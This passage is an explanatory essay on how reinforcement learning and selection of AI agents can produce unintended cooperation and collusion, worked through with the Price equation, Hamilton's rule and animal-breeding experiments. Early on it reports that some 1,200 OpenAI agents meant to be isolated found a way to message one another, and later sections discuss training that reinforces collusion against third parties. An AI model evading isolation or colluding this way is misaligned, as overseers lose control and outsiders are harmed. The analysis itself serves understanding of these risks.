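# How competitive training can produce unintended coordination among AI agents

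## Competing AI agents and the puzzle of cooperation

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes a series of actions towards a task, such as repairing a program or setting prices in an online shop. One model can run many times at once, and each run counts as one agent. Developers constantly score and rank agents, match them against one another in games, and keep the versions that do best. Agents under this kind of pressure sometimes coordinate their actions even though no designer instructed them to or meant to reward it. The origin of this unintended coordination is a puzzle, because competition would seem to favour agents that serve only their own score and spend no effort helping rivals.

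The same puzzle appears in biology. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants than its rivals, yet West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out that unrelated ants will start a colony together because each has a better chance that way than alone. Among AI agents, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

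### How reward shapes an agent

Much of the pressure on such agents comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) breaks it into three steps: the model produces a number of action sequences, a performance function evaluates each of them, and an update changes the model so as to raise that evaluation. The evaluation is the reward, and the program or model that issues it is the scorer. The update acts on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix how probable each action is in each situation. For a run with reward R, it shifts the weights in proportion to

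(R − b) × ∇ log π

Here π is the probability that the model gave to the actions it took, ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make those actions more probable, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the run's reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly describes the calculation as working out which weights contributed to an action and whether that action should become more or less common.

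The update formula has no term for the designers' intentions or for whether the agent beat another agent. If an agent helped another agent and then earned a high reward, the update strengthens the helping along with everything else the agent did in that run.

### Four things that people call competition

Whether agents have any reason to help one another depends on how much the others lose when one agent succeeds. A situation is zero-sum when the agents' gains and losses always cancel out. People call at least four kinds of arrangement "competitive", and most of them are not zero-sum.

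Two opponents in a game are the clear case. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a bargaining game, under the condition that the two players' rewards add up to zero. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and a draw gives both of them 0. No pair of moves can leave both players better off, so neither has anything to gain from cooperating. (A third player would change this, since two can share what they take from the one left out.)

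The players in *SPIRAL* were also copies of each other. In self-play, one model plays both seats, so whenever it improves, it also faces a stronger opponent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to hundreds of variants of such games in *GameSmith*. They note that the return averaged over both seats is zero whatever the model does, which would leave nothing to train on. Their update therefore treats each seat in turn as the learner and the opponent's moves as a fixed part of the environment. The winner's and loser's moves both update the same weights, so the two seats compete for reward but not for survival.

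Agents do compete for survival when developers produce several variants, score them and keep only the better ones. If ten variants compete for five places, one can gain a place only if another loses one, but all ten can still improve their scores. When only rank matters, lowering a rival's score can help a variant as much as raising its own. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that selection on relative performance could favour aggression, deception and spite. But two variants that help each other may also outscore the other eight. The survey describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Cooperation held up among agents built on one company's model and declined among agents built on another's. Those models are long out of date, but the result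 suggests that the selection rule alone does not determine whether agents cooperate. The Price equation, an accounting identity from population genetics, separates the advantage of outperforming others in one's group from the advantage of belonging to a successful group.

Market rivals are in a different position again, because both can gain at their customers' expense. Suppose two shops buy an item for 1 and split a hundred customers, each of whom will pay up to 3 for it. Each shop earns 50 at a price of 2 and 100 at a price of 3. If one shop cuts its price to 2.90 while the other stays at 3, it takes every customer and earns 190, which is why competition ordinarily pulls prices down. Game theorists call such a setting mixed-motive, because the shops compete for customers but both benefit when customers pay more.

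The remaining arrangement looks the most competitive on paper and is perhaps the least so. Much of the training of language models compares separate runs that never meet. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *OR Else* (2026) traces it from the paper *DeepSeekMath* to the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts one problem several times, and each attempt receives a grade relative to the group:

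A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets a grade of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. The grades always sum to zero because the mean is subtracted from each reward. If a second attempt also succeeds, the first one's grade falls from 1.73 to 1. If all four succeed, every grade is zero and, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes, the model learns nothing from the problem.

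All four attempts can earn the full reward of 1, so this is not a zero-sum contest. The grade only determines how strongly each attempt changes the weights that all four share, and an attempt with a low grade does not lose a place to another. As long as the runs cannot reach one another, the comparison gives them no way to harm or help each other. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 had found a way to reach one another, and a passing score for one took nothing from the rest, so calling them rivals would have obscured what they stood to gain by working together.

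### Cooperation, coordination, collusion and group-level goals

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent, whether or not the cooperating agent loses anything by it. An agent that leaves a working tool in a folder where another agent can use it has cooperated, even if leaving it there took no effort. Biologists often use a stricter definition. West and colleagues count a trait as cooperative only if it evolved at least partly because it benefits others, which rules out accidental by-products. Outsiders seldom know enough about a model's training to apply that test to an AI agent, so the broader definition is more practical here.

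Agents coordinate when they fit their actions together. Drivers, for example, coordinate when they all keep to the left. Keeping to the right would work equally well, as long as they all did it.

Collusion is cooperation that harms a third party or breaks the rules the agents are under. If the two shops' pricing programs both settled at 3, that would be collusion against the customers. Hammond and colleagues observe that there is no universal definition, and that older usage tends to imply secrecy and often lawbreaking. Defining collusion by who is harmed avoids the question of intent, which is hard to make sense of for a simple pricing program.

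A group-level goal is an outcome that a group reliably works towards and that is not simply the sum of its members' own aims. In the survey's example, supposing that a termite colony aims to build a mound predicts the colony's behaviour rather well, although the same assumption about a single termite predicts little. This test is deliberately modest, since it requires only that attributing a goal helps prediction and leaves open whether anything in the colony represents the mound. Writing in early 2025, before the OpenAI incidents, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of such collective agency among advanced AI agents.

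### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model in game theory of why cooperation is difficult even when it would benefit everyone. Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
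| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both cooperating. The game is not zero-sum, since the joint payoff ranges from 2 to 6.

The same payoffs determine how selection changes a population. Suppose a share p of the agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and agents are paired at random. Cooperators earn 3p on average, and defectors earn 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defectors therefore earn 1 + p more than cooperators, which is positive for every value of p. If agents that earn more leave more copies, cooperators eventually die out. In a population that starts with mostly cooperators, the average payoff falls from near 3 towards 1, even though selection favours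 the higher earners throughout.

This calculation depends on random pairing, and the argument for defecting depends on the players choosing independently. The second assumption is doubtful for AI agents, because an agent may well face a copy of itself. Some decision theorists, as Hammond and colleagues recount, hold that a player should then cooperate, because a near-double will probably make the same choice. Suppose the two players choose alike with probability q, and a player treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Its expected payoff is then 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating is better once q exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The objection is that choosing to cooperate does not cause the copy to cooperate, so defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the copy chooses. Two runs of one model also don't always choose alike, since they may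 see different information and language models usually pick their words partly at random.

### The major transitions

Evolution has overcome the dilemma several times. The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry brought the cases together in 1995, in the book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* and an accompanying paper. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. A bacterium began living inside an archaeon, another simple cell, and the pair gave rise to the type of complex cell that animals and plants share. Cells joined into multicellular bodies. Some insects formed colonies in which only a few members reproduce. In each case, units that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger individual, which is what biologists now usually mean by a major transition.

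Maynard Smith and Szathmáry originally defined the transitions more loosely, mainly as changes in how living things store and pass on information, and their list of eight ended with human language. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics objected that the list lacked unity because people do not become a higher-level individual by speaking to one another. West and colleagues therefore leave out language, sex and the genetic code. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, dropped sex as a separate entry but kept language, and defended the older pairing of the two themes. The narrower list is the useful one for studying how rivals come to cooperate.

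These cases share the problem of cheats, which benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. They are the defectors in the population above. West and colleagues argue that cooperation needs both an advantage in working together and a mechanism that directs the benefits back to the cooperator or its relatives. The one-shot dilemma with random pairing has the advantage but lacks the mechanism. Even established cooperation does not necessarily lead to a new individual. The cells of some slime moulds gather into a fruiting body when conditions are harsh, but they can live singly for many generations, and there is still enough conflict among them for cheats to prosper.

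AI training differs from natural selection because people direct it. They choose the tasks, write the scorer and can replace either overnight. Natural selection also works through reproduction, while a training update changes an agent's behaviour without any agent leaving offspring. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes today's large language models as persisting without descent. Retraining carries improvements into the next version, which is closer to the inheritance of acquired characteristics than to natural selection. Hammond and colleagues liken the adjustment of one model's weights to the growth of a single organism. They compare natural selection with the choices developers, customers and regulators make about which models to copy, replace or ban.

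Biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this counts as evolution, but the arithmetic of the dilemma does not depend on the answer. It requires only that more successful behaviour becomes more common, which reinforcement learning can bring about as well as breeding can. Other results in biology do depend on kinship, or on groups that produce new groups, and those apply only where training has an equivalent.

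## How selection works on individuals and on groups at once

Defectors win the one-shot prisoner's dilemma when agents meet at random, but few populations mix that thoroughly. Animals live in families and herds, and AI agents often work in teams. Within a group, defectors do better than cooperators, but a group with many cooperators may do better than a group with few. Multilevel selection is selection that acts both between individuals within groups and between the groups themselves. In the early 1970s, George Price found an equation that separates these two effects and adds them up.

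### The Price equation

The equation describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it, in slightly fuller notation, as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait. If cooperators have a z of 1 and defectors a z of 0, the average z̄ is the share of cooperators, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. The relative fitness w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, divided by the population's average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is each individual's difference from the average fitness times its difference from the average trait value, averaged over the population. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the last term, Δz is the difference in trait value between an individual's offspring and the individual,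 and E stands for the average over the population.

In words, the change in a trait's average is the effect of selection plus the effect of imperfect copying. The second term includes mutation and would also include any retraining a developer gave an agent after choosing it for its score. When offspring are exact copies of their parents, the second term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change.

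The equation follows from the definitions of an average and of fitness, so it holds for any two populations in which each member of the second descends from a member of the first. Critics have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but obvious. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told this. The equation predicts nothing by itself, but it defines selection precisely, and the definition does not require competition for scarce resources. Selection occurs even when every lineage grows, as long as some grow faster than others.

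When the population consists of groups of equal size and the copying is exact, the covariance splits in two:

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + average over the groups of Cov(w, z) within each group

W is the average relative fitness of a group's members, and Z is the share of cooperators among them. The between-group term is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member. The within-group term is negative when cooperators do worse than defectors in the same group. Gardner stresses that there is no general reason for either term to outweigh the other.

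### Two groups of ten

Suppose one group of ten has 8 cooperators and another group of ten has 2. Each individual would leave 10 offspring if nobody cooperated. Each cooperator gives up 1 offspring to create a benefit worth 5, which is shared equally among all ten members of its group, including the cooperator. Every member therefore gains 0.5 per cooperator, which comes to 4 in the first group and 1 in the second.

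| | Cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | All offspring | Cooperators among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | 8 of 10 (80%) | 13 | 14 | 132 | 104 (78.8%) |
| **Second group** | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 | 11 | 108 | 20 (18.5%) |
| **Whole population** | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12.4 | 11.6 | 240 | 124 (51.7%) |

The cooperators' share falls within each group, because a defector leaves one more offspring than a cooperator in the same group. Their share of the whole population still rises, from 50 to 51.7 per cent, because most cooperators live in the first group, which produces 132 of the 240 offspring. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

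The two-level equation shows where the gain comes from. Average fitness in the population is 12. The groups average 13.2 and 10.8, each 1.2 away from 12, and their shares of cooperators are each 0.3 away from the overall 0.5. The between-group covariance is therefore 1.2 × 0.3, or 0.36. The covariance within a group equals the share of cooperators times the share of defectors times the difference in fitness. This is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−1), or −0.16, in both groups, so the average within-group covariance is also −0.16. Adding this to the between-group covariance gives 0.20. Dividing by 12 converts offspring to relative fitness and gives 0.0167, the rise of 1.7 percentage points in the table.

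If each group instead has five cooperators, both groups average 12 offspring per member, so the between-group term is zero. Each cooperator leaves 11.5 offspring and each defector 12.5, which makes the within-group term −0.25, and the cooperators' share falls from 50 to 47.9 per cent. The total number of cooperators and the effects of cooperating are the same as before, so the change in outcome comes only from how the cooperators are distributed. An uneven distribution may not be enough to prevent this decline. With seven cooperators in one group and three in the other, their share still falls, to 49.6 per cent.

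A favourable start does not last by itself either. If the groups of eight and two keep breeding in isolation under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators rises for eight generations, to about 59 per cent, and then falls. By that time the first group has far outgrown the second, and the share of cooperators inside it has been falling all along. Cooperation persists only if something keeps re-creating the differences between groups.

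### Hamilton's rule and assortment

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had approached the problem from the individual's side in 1964, several years before Price. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is the relatedness between them. For full siblings r is about one half, so a gene for helping siblings spreads if the help is worth more than twice what it costs. The helper loses offspring, but the sibling may well carry the same gene and leaves more.

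Hamilton's rule follows from the Price equation. Suppose that an individual's fitness is a baseline, minus c if it cooperates, plus b times the share z′ of cooperators among those whose help it receives. The covariance between fitness and cooperating is then −c Var(z) + b Cov(z, z′), where Var(z), the variance, measures how much individuals differ in the trait. Defining r as Cov(z, z′) ÷ Var(z) gives

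Δz̄ = (rb − c) × Var(z) ÷ average fitness

and the share of cooperators rises exactly when rb exceeds c. On this definition r need not measure ancestry. It measures how much more help cooperators receive than defectors do.

In the groups of eight and two, the average cooperator belongs to a group that is 68 per cent cooperators, and the average defector to one that is 32 per cent cooperators. The difference, 0.36, is r. Multiplying r by the benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1, so cooperation spreads. Multiplying the surplus of 0.8 by the variance of 0.25 gives 0.20, the same total as adding the two levels. In the groups of five and five, cooperators and defectors belong to groups with the same mix, so r is zero and cooperation declines no matter how large the benefit is.

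Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, analysed this same sharing game and concluded that both accounts depend on assortment, the degree to which helpers receive help from other helpers more often than they would by chance. When large populations form groups at random, cooperators and defectors have equally helpful companions on average, so a cooperator does better than a defector only if its own share of the benefit it creates exceeds the cost. Here that share is 0.5 and the cost is 1, so random groups of ten would not sustain cooperation.

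Kinship is one source of assortment, because relatives tend to live close together and behave alike. Fletcher and Doebeli used a thought experiment to show that it isn't the only one. Two genes, A and B, each cause a bacterium to make an enzyme that benefits its partner but reduces its own fitness. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and pairs bacteria that make neither enzyme with one another. Help from a carrier of A never reaches another carrier of A, yet both genes spread and the non-producers die out. By the same reasoning, agents built on two companies' models could come to cooperate without sharing any weights, provided that each side's help went mainly to agents that helped in return. Even among strangers who meet at random, help can go mainly to helpers if individuals help only those who have helped them.

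Assortment can also be negative. In the groups of five and five, a cooperator has four other cooperators among its nine companions, while a defector has five, so r, counting only help from others, is 4/9 − 5/9, or −1/9. Hamilton's rule then allows for spite, because harm is a negative benefit and multiplying it by a negative r gives a positive number. An individual in this group gains by harming its companions if the total harm, spread evenly over them, is more than nine times what it loses by doing so. In a group of a hundred, the harm would have to be more than 99 times the loss. Hammond and colleagues' warning that selection on relative performance could favour spite therefore applies most strongly to small groups whose members compete mainly with one another.

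### When groups split and die out

In the worked example, groups are only settings in which individuals breed. In a model that Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published in 2006, groups also multiply and disappear. Individuals play a cooperation game within their group, and those with higher payoffs reproduce more often. Offspring stay in their parent's group. When a group outgrows its maximum size, it usually loses one member at random, but occasionally it splits in two, and another randomly chosen group dies out to make room. Groups with more cooperators grow faster, so they reach the splitting size sooner and replace the others, even though the model has no rule that scores groups.

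Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours cooperators if

b/c > 1 + n/m

where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. "Favours" has a precise meaning here: the descendants of a single cooperator are more likely to take over the whole population than they would be if cooperating made no difference to fitness.

If 2,000 individuals live in 100 groups of at most 20, selection favors helping only when the benefit exceeds 1 + 20/100, or 1.2, times the helper's loss. If they live in 20 groups of at most 100, the benefit must exceed 1 + 100/20, or 6, times the loss. Small groups differ in composition by chance, which allows selection to act between them, and having more groups means that more of them can be replaced.

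The simple formula assumes that payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction, that groups rarely split, that n and m are large, and that individuals don't migrate between groups. Migration raises the threshold because it makes groups more alike. Developers who discard half of their agents in each round select far more strongly than the formula assumes, so they can use it to tell which way the threshold will move but not to calculate its exact value.

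In the model, every group also competes equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that earlier group selection models share this assumption and examines what happens without it. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and neighbouring groups resemble each other, a cooperative group competes mostly against other cooperative groups, which are hard to displace. Much of the advantage of belonging to a cooperative group then disappears. A developer who compares teams of agents only with close variants of the same team might create a similar situation.

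### Hens selected by the cage

Breeders have tested selection between groups on animals, often for commercial reasons. Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, so farms have long trimmed their beaks. A breeder who picks the best individual layers may be picking hens that do well at their cagemates' expense.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a different programme, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each sire together in a cage and selected or rejected the cage as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, with most of the improvement in survival coming by the third. Annual egg production per hen initially placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237, largely because average survival rose from 169 to 348 days. In the sixth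 generation, an unselected line kept in single-bird cages, where no hen could peck another, had a similar mortality of 9.1 per cent.

In the terms of the Price equation, Muir had brought the within-group term close to zero. A hen that laid well by injuring her cagemates gained nothing if the whole cage was then rejected, while a peaceful hen shared in her cage's success. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that selection on individual hens from the same base population had the opposite effect, worsening survival and increasing feather pecking and cannibalism.

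But Muir's cages held close relatives, so the hen experiment alone cannot separate the effect of selecting groups from the effect of kinship. A quail experiment by Muir and his co-authors came closer to separating them. They selected two lines of quail for weight at 43 days, housing 16 birds to a cage. Cagemates in one line had the same father, while those in the other all had different fathers. Over 18 overlapping rounds of breeding, 43-day weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the kin-housed line and 0.13 grams in the mixed line. In the later rounds, 6.6 per cent of the kin-housed birds died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5 per cent of the others.

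The researchers ranked the birds in both lines by the same standard formula, which estimates a bird's genetic merit partly from its relatives' records. The formula therefore gave some weight to the cage's performance when relatives lived together, and none when they lived in different cages. Relatedness within cages and selection on group performance increased together, so the tenfold difference in weight gain reflects their combined effect. Muir and colleagues calculated that the two reinforce each other, and that with half-siblings in a cage, giving group performance about a fifth of the weight in selection would achieve nearly as much as selecting on group performance alone.

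*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, describes older experiments which suggest that group selection can work without close kinship. Wade put flour beetles into groups at random and selected whole groups for larger or smaller populations. Group selection worked in both directions, while selection on individual beetles did not work. Goodnight found a similar contrast for leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis*.

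In all of these cases a person selected the groups, so the experiments are weak evidence about how often group selection matters in the wild. That limitation matters less for AI agents, because a developer who keeps or discards entire teams is also selecting groups deliberately, as Muir did with cages. If the agents vary in traits that help their teammates, and copies inherit those traits, the developer could expect the traits to spread. Training that instead uses a team's score to adjust weights its members share is a separate case.

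### Is group selection more than kin selection?

Biologists in the first half of the twentieth century often explained behaviours as good for the species. In the 1960s George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selfish individuals would usually outcompete those that acted for the good of the group, and that selection on individuals explained most of the same facts more simply. Hamilton's theory of kin selection became the standard explanation for behaviour that helps others but disadvantages the helper. From the 1970s new models and experiments revived interest in selection between groups, and biologists have disagreed ever since about whether it is a separate process or kin selection described differently.

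The argument that kin selection and group selection are a single process rests on algebra. Kin selection theory divides the covariance between cooperating and fitness into the effect of one's own behaviour and the effect of one's companions' behaviour. Group selection theory divides the same covariance into differences between groups and differences within them. In the worked example, 0.36 − 0.16 and (1.8 − 1) × 0.25 both equal 0.20. Gardner concludes that the decades-long debate was largely about nothing. In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) showed that kin selection theory yields all the results of the model that Traulsen and Nowak had presented as showing a distinctive process. If the two accounts always agree about the outcome, we cannot choose between them by measuring how far cooperation spreads. The choice is then practical, and in *Social semantics*,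 West, Griffin and Gardner prefer kin selection because its models are easier to build and to apply to particular species.

Defenders of group selection reply that two calculations can give the same total while attributing it to different causes. This is a good point, but it also counts against careless use of their own method. Suppose that a trait adds 1 to its bearer's fitness and has no effect on anyone else. Put eight bearers in one group of ten and two in the other, with a baseline of 10 as before. The groups average 10.8 and 10.2, and the between-group covariance is 0.09, although no individual has affected another. It would be a mistake to read this between-group term as a measure of group selection, because only individual advantage is at work. Martins and Nomura (2026) explain in *Beyond formal equivalence* that dividing a total in this way shows the level at which selection acts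 only when the terms match the process that produced the figures. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, groups do split and die out, so an account that follows only individuals can get the final numbers right but leave out the events that determined them.

A similar objection applies to Hamilton's rule. Researchers who claim that it holds without exception usually obtain the benefit b and the cost c by fitting a straight line to data on one generation. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes that they must already know whether the trait increased before they can fit the line, so the resulting rule makes no new prediction. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a family of such rules, one for each way fitness might depend on behaviour, and all of them always give the right direction of change. Generality is therefore no reason to prefer the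 classical version, and its b and c describe real benefits and costs only if the effects of helping simply add together.

They often don't. Imagine that helping costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3, but only when both partners help. A shared file format is like this, since adopting it is useless unless the other side adopts it too. In van Veelen's version of the rule for such cases, cooperation spreads if

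3 × (r + (1 − r) p̄) > 1

where p̄ is the share of cooperators at the time. With random pairing r is zero, so cooperation spreads once more than a third of the population cooperates and dies out below that. If r is 0.25, the threshold drops to one ninth. A rule with a fixed r, b and c has no place for a threshold of this kind, because it gives the same answer whether cooperators are rare or common.

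Few specialists now take either extreme position. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies built around models of group or multilevel selection, and 68 of them discussed whether the approaches are equivalent. Of those 68, 12 treated the approaches as equivalent without qualification, 3 denied it outright, 14 accepted that the mathematics is equivalent but held that the explanations differ, and 39 said the answer depends on the case. The middle positions outnumber the extremes by more than three to one, though the exact counts deserve some caution because one author classified all the studies.

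The algebraic argument is convincing about outcomes, at least where the effects of helping add together, but much less convincing about causes. Someone who wants to know whether cooperation will spread among AI agents doesn't need to settle the dispute. On either account, the cooperators in the worked example rise to 51.7 per cent when their groups differ and fall to 47.9 per cent when the groups are alike. On either account, it also matters who receives the help and whether developers copy successful individuals or successful groups.

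Selection between groups does not by itself give a group a goal of its own. Martins and Nomura distinguish selection at a given level from adaptation at that level, which means a design that serves the whole. Muir's hens became easier to live with because cages of peaceful birds produced more eggs, but each hen remained a separate animal that could reproduce without her cagemates. In the major transitions, members lost most of that independence, and in many transitions some arrangement also stopped them from gaining at one another's expense.

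## What individual rewards, team rewards and shared weights each reinforce

Developers of AI agents can select whole teams, as Muir selected cages of hens, but more often they keep one model and adjust its weights after each batch of runs. The average effect of such an update still has the same mathematical form as the selection term of the Price equation, so the algebra of the previous section also shows when training will make an agent more likely to help others at its own disadvantage.

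### The policy gradient as a covariance

The simplest case is an agent whose willingness to help depends on a single adjustable number, θ. Its probability of helping is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ))

which rises from near 0 to near 1 as θ increases. Let z be 1 in a run where the agent helps and 0 in a run where it doesn't. For this agent, the term ∇ log π in the update formula works out to z − p, which is positive after helping and negative after not helping. A run with reward R therefore changes θ by

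α × (R − baseline) × (z − p)

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. (The letter b, which stood for the baseline earlier, stands for a benefit from here on, as in Hamilton's rule.)

Over many runs z averages p, so z − p averages zero, and a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action has no effect on the average. What remains is the average of R × (z − p), which is the covariance between reward and helping:

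expected change in θ = α × Cov(R, z)

Suppose the agent helps in 20 per cent of its runs, and those runs earn 6 on average while the others earn 5. The covariance between helping and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × (6 − 5), or 0.16, so training makes helping more likely. Because the agent chooses partly at random, chance differences between runs average out over many runs, and the covariance measures the effect of helping on the reward. In a single batch, those chance differences also affect the covariance.

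The selection term of the Price equation is Cov(w, z), with relative fitness in place of reward. This covariance is calculated across the individuals in a population, while the one in training is calculated across the attempts of a single model. The two processes also differ in speed. With the same figures, natural selection would raise the share of helpers from 20 to 23.1 per cent in one generation. Training changes θ, and p then changes by only p(1 − p) times as much, which is a quarter as much when p is a half and about a hundredth when p is 1 per cent. An agent that almost never helps will therefore learn to help slowly, even if helping brings a high reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes a modified update that, in simple cases, matches the replicator equation, the standard description of how natural selection changes the shares of competing types.

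Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the parallel to most common learning algorithms. Selection changes a population's average trait by the trait's variance times the slope of fitness on the trait. As the population narrows around its average, that slope becomes the gradient that a learning algorithm follows. Frank describes the result as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies what earns reward.

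### Four ways of rewarding one act

The four results below are derived here from this covariance, not taken from a published source. Agents work in teams, and in each run each agent either performs a certain act or doesn't. The act lowers the agent's own score by c and raises its teammates' combined score by b. All the agents are copies with the same weights, so they have the same probability p of performing the act, but each makes its own partly random choice. The variance of z is p(1 − p).

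Under individual reward, an agent's score is a constant, minus c if it acts, plus any help it receives. If that help does not depend on whether the agent acted, it adds nothing to the covariance between reward and acting. That covariance is then −c Var(z), so the act becomes less frequent no matter how large b is.

Shared weights do not prevent this, even though a benefit to one copy feeds into the weights of all. The benefit raises the teammate's reward, which multiplies the teammate's own z − p, so it strengthens whatever the teammate was doing when the help arrived. If the teammate was idle, the update strengthens idleness. Over many runs these effects cancel out, leaving only the helper's own loss of reward. When b exceeds c, all the copies would score higher if p rose, but the update does not push p in that direction, because it compares an agent's own actions while treating everyone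 else's behaviour as fixed. The same comparison leads the player in the one-shot dilemma to defect against a double, since cooperating would not cause the double to cooperate.

The result changes if an agent receives more help in the runs where it helps. If r is again the covariance between help given and help received, divided by Var(z), then the covariance between helping and reward is (rb − c) Var(z), and helping spreads when rb exceeds c. For a learning agent, r is calculated across its own runs, so two identical copies that each independently help half the time have an r of zero. For r to be positive, something has to link the help an agent receives to the help it gives, such as a partner that reciprocates. Designers can also write relatedness into the reward. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual all-or-nothing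 team with a "family", in which agents cooperate to the degree that they share simulated genes.

With a team reward, every member receives the team's total score. One agent's act changes that total by b − c, and its teammates' choices are independent of its own, so the covariance is (b − c) Var(z). The act spreads when b exceeds c. The same holds if each agent has its own weights, so the team reward is what favours the sacrifice.

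The benefit b includes only what teammates gain. If the act also harms an outsider by ten times that amount, the covariance stays the same, so a team reward reinforces collusion as readily as honest teamwork. The result also depends on the team sharing the costs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) examines agents that each receive only a share of what the team produces but bear the whole cost of their own effort, such as checking a plan for hazards to someone else. If an agent receives a quarter of a benefit of 3 and bears a cost of 1, it gains 0.75 and loses 1, so it learns to hold back even though the total benefit is three times the cost.

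The fourth arrangement has a team reward but takes the baseline from within the team. Every member receives the same score, so each one's difference from the team average is zero and the agents learn nothing. The baseline has to come from other teams attempting the same problem, so that every member of a better-than-average team gets the same positive grade. *Dr. MAS* (2026) gives the general formula for comparing whole multi-agent runs in this way. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares eight runs of each problem and uses the same grading rule whether the agents share trainable weights or each role has its own, so the choice of baseline is separate from the choice to share weights.

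The table gives the four results, with example values for a cost of 1, a benefit of 3, an r of 0.5 and agents that act half the time.

| Arrangement | Covariance of reward and act | Example | Act spreads when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual reward, help received unrelated to own act** | −c Var(z) | −0.25 | never |
| **Individual reward, assortment r** | (rb − c) Var(z) | +0.125 | rb > c |
| **Team reward, baseline from other teams** | (b − c) Var(z) | +0.50 | b > c |
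| **Team reward, baseline from the same team** | 0 | 0 | no training signal |

A baseline from within the team does more harm to cooperation when members keep their individual rewards. In a team of four with the same costs and benefits, a helper loses 1 and each of its three teammates gains 1. The team average rises by 0.5, so the helper's reward relative to that average falls by 1.5. Training therefore discourages helping more strongly when it benefits teammates more. This is the within-group term of the Price equation with no between-group term to offset it.

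So training does not reward self-sacrifice just because the agents are copies. It can much more easily reinforce help that takes little from the helper and that others return. If posting a note lowers an agent's reward by 0.01 and raises the others' combined reward by 1, r only needs to exceed 0.01. Agents trained on purely individual rewards could learn to post such notes if posting made them even slightly more likely to receive something useful back.

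### Clones that evolved to share

Experiments with evolved robots provide the cleanest test of the condition rb > c. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an early experiment that Waibel, Keller and Floreano published in 2009. Ten small wheeled robots shared an arena with tokens they could push to a white wall. Pushing a large token to the wall took at least two robots and earned every robot in the group one point. A single robot could push a small token, which earned a point for that robot alone. The population had 100 such groups, and robots with higher scores contributed more copies of their simulated genes to the next generation.

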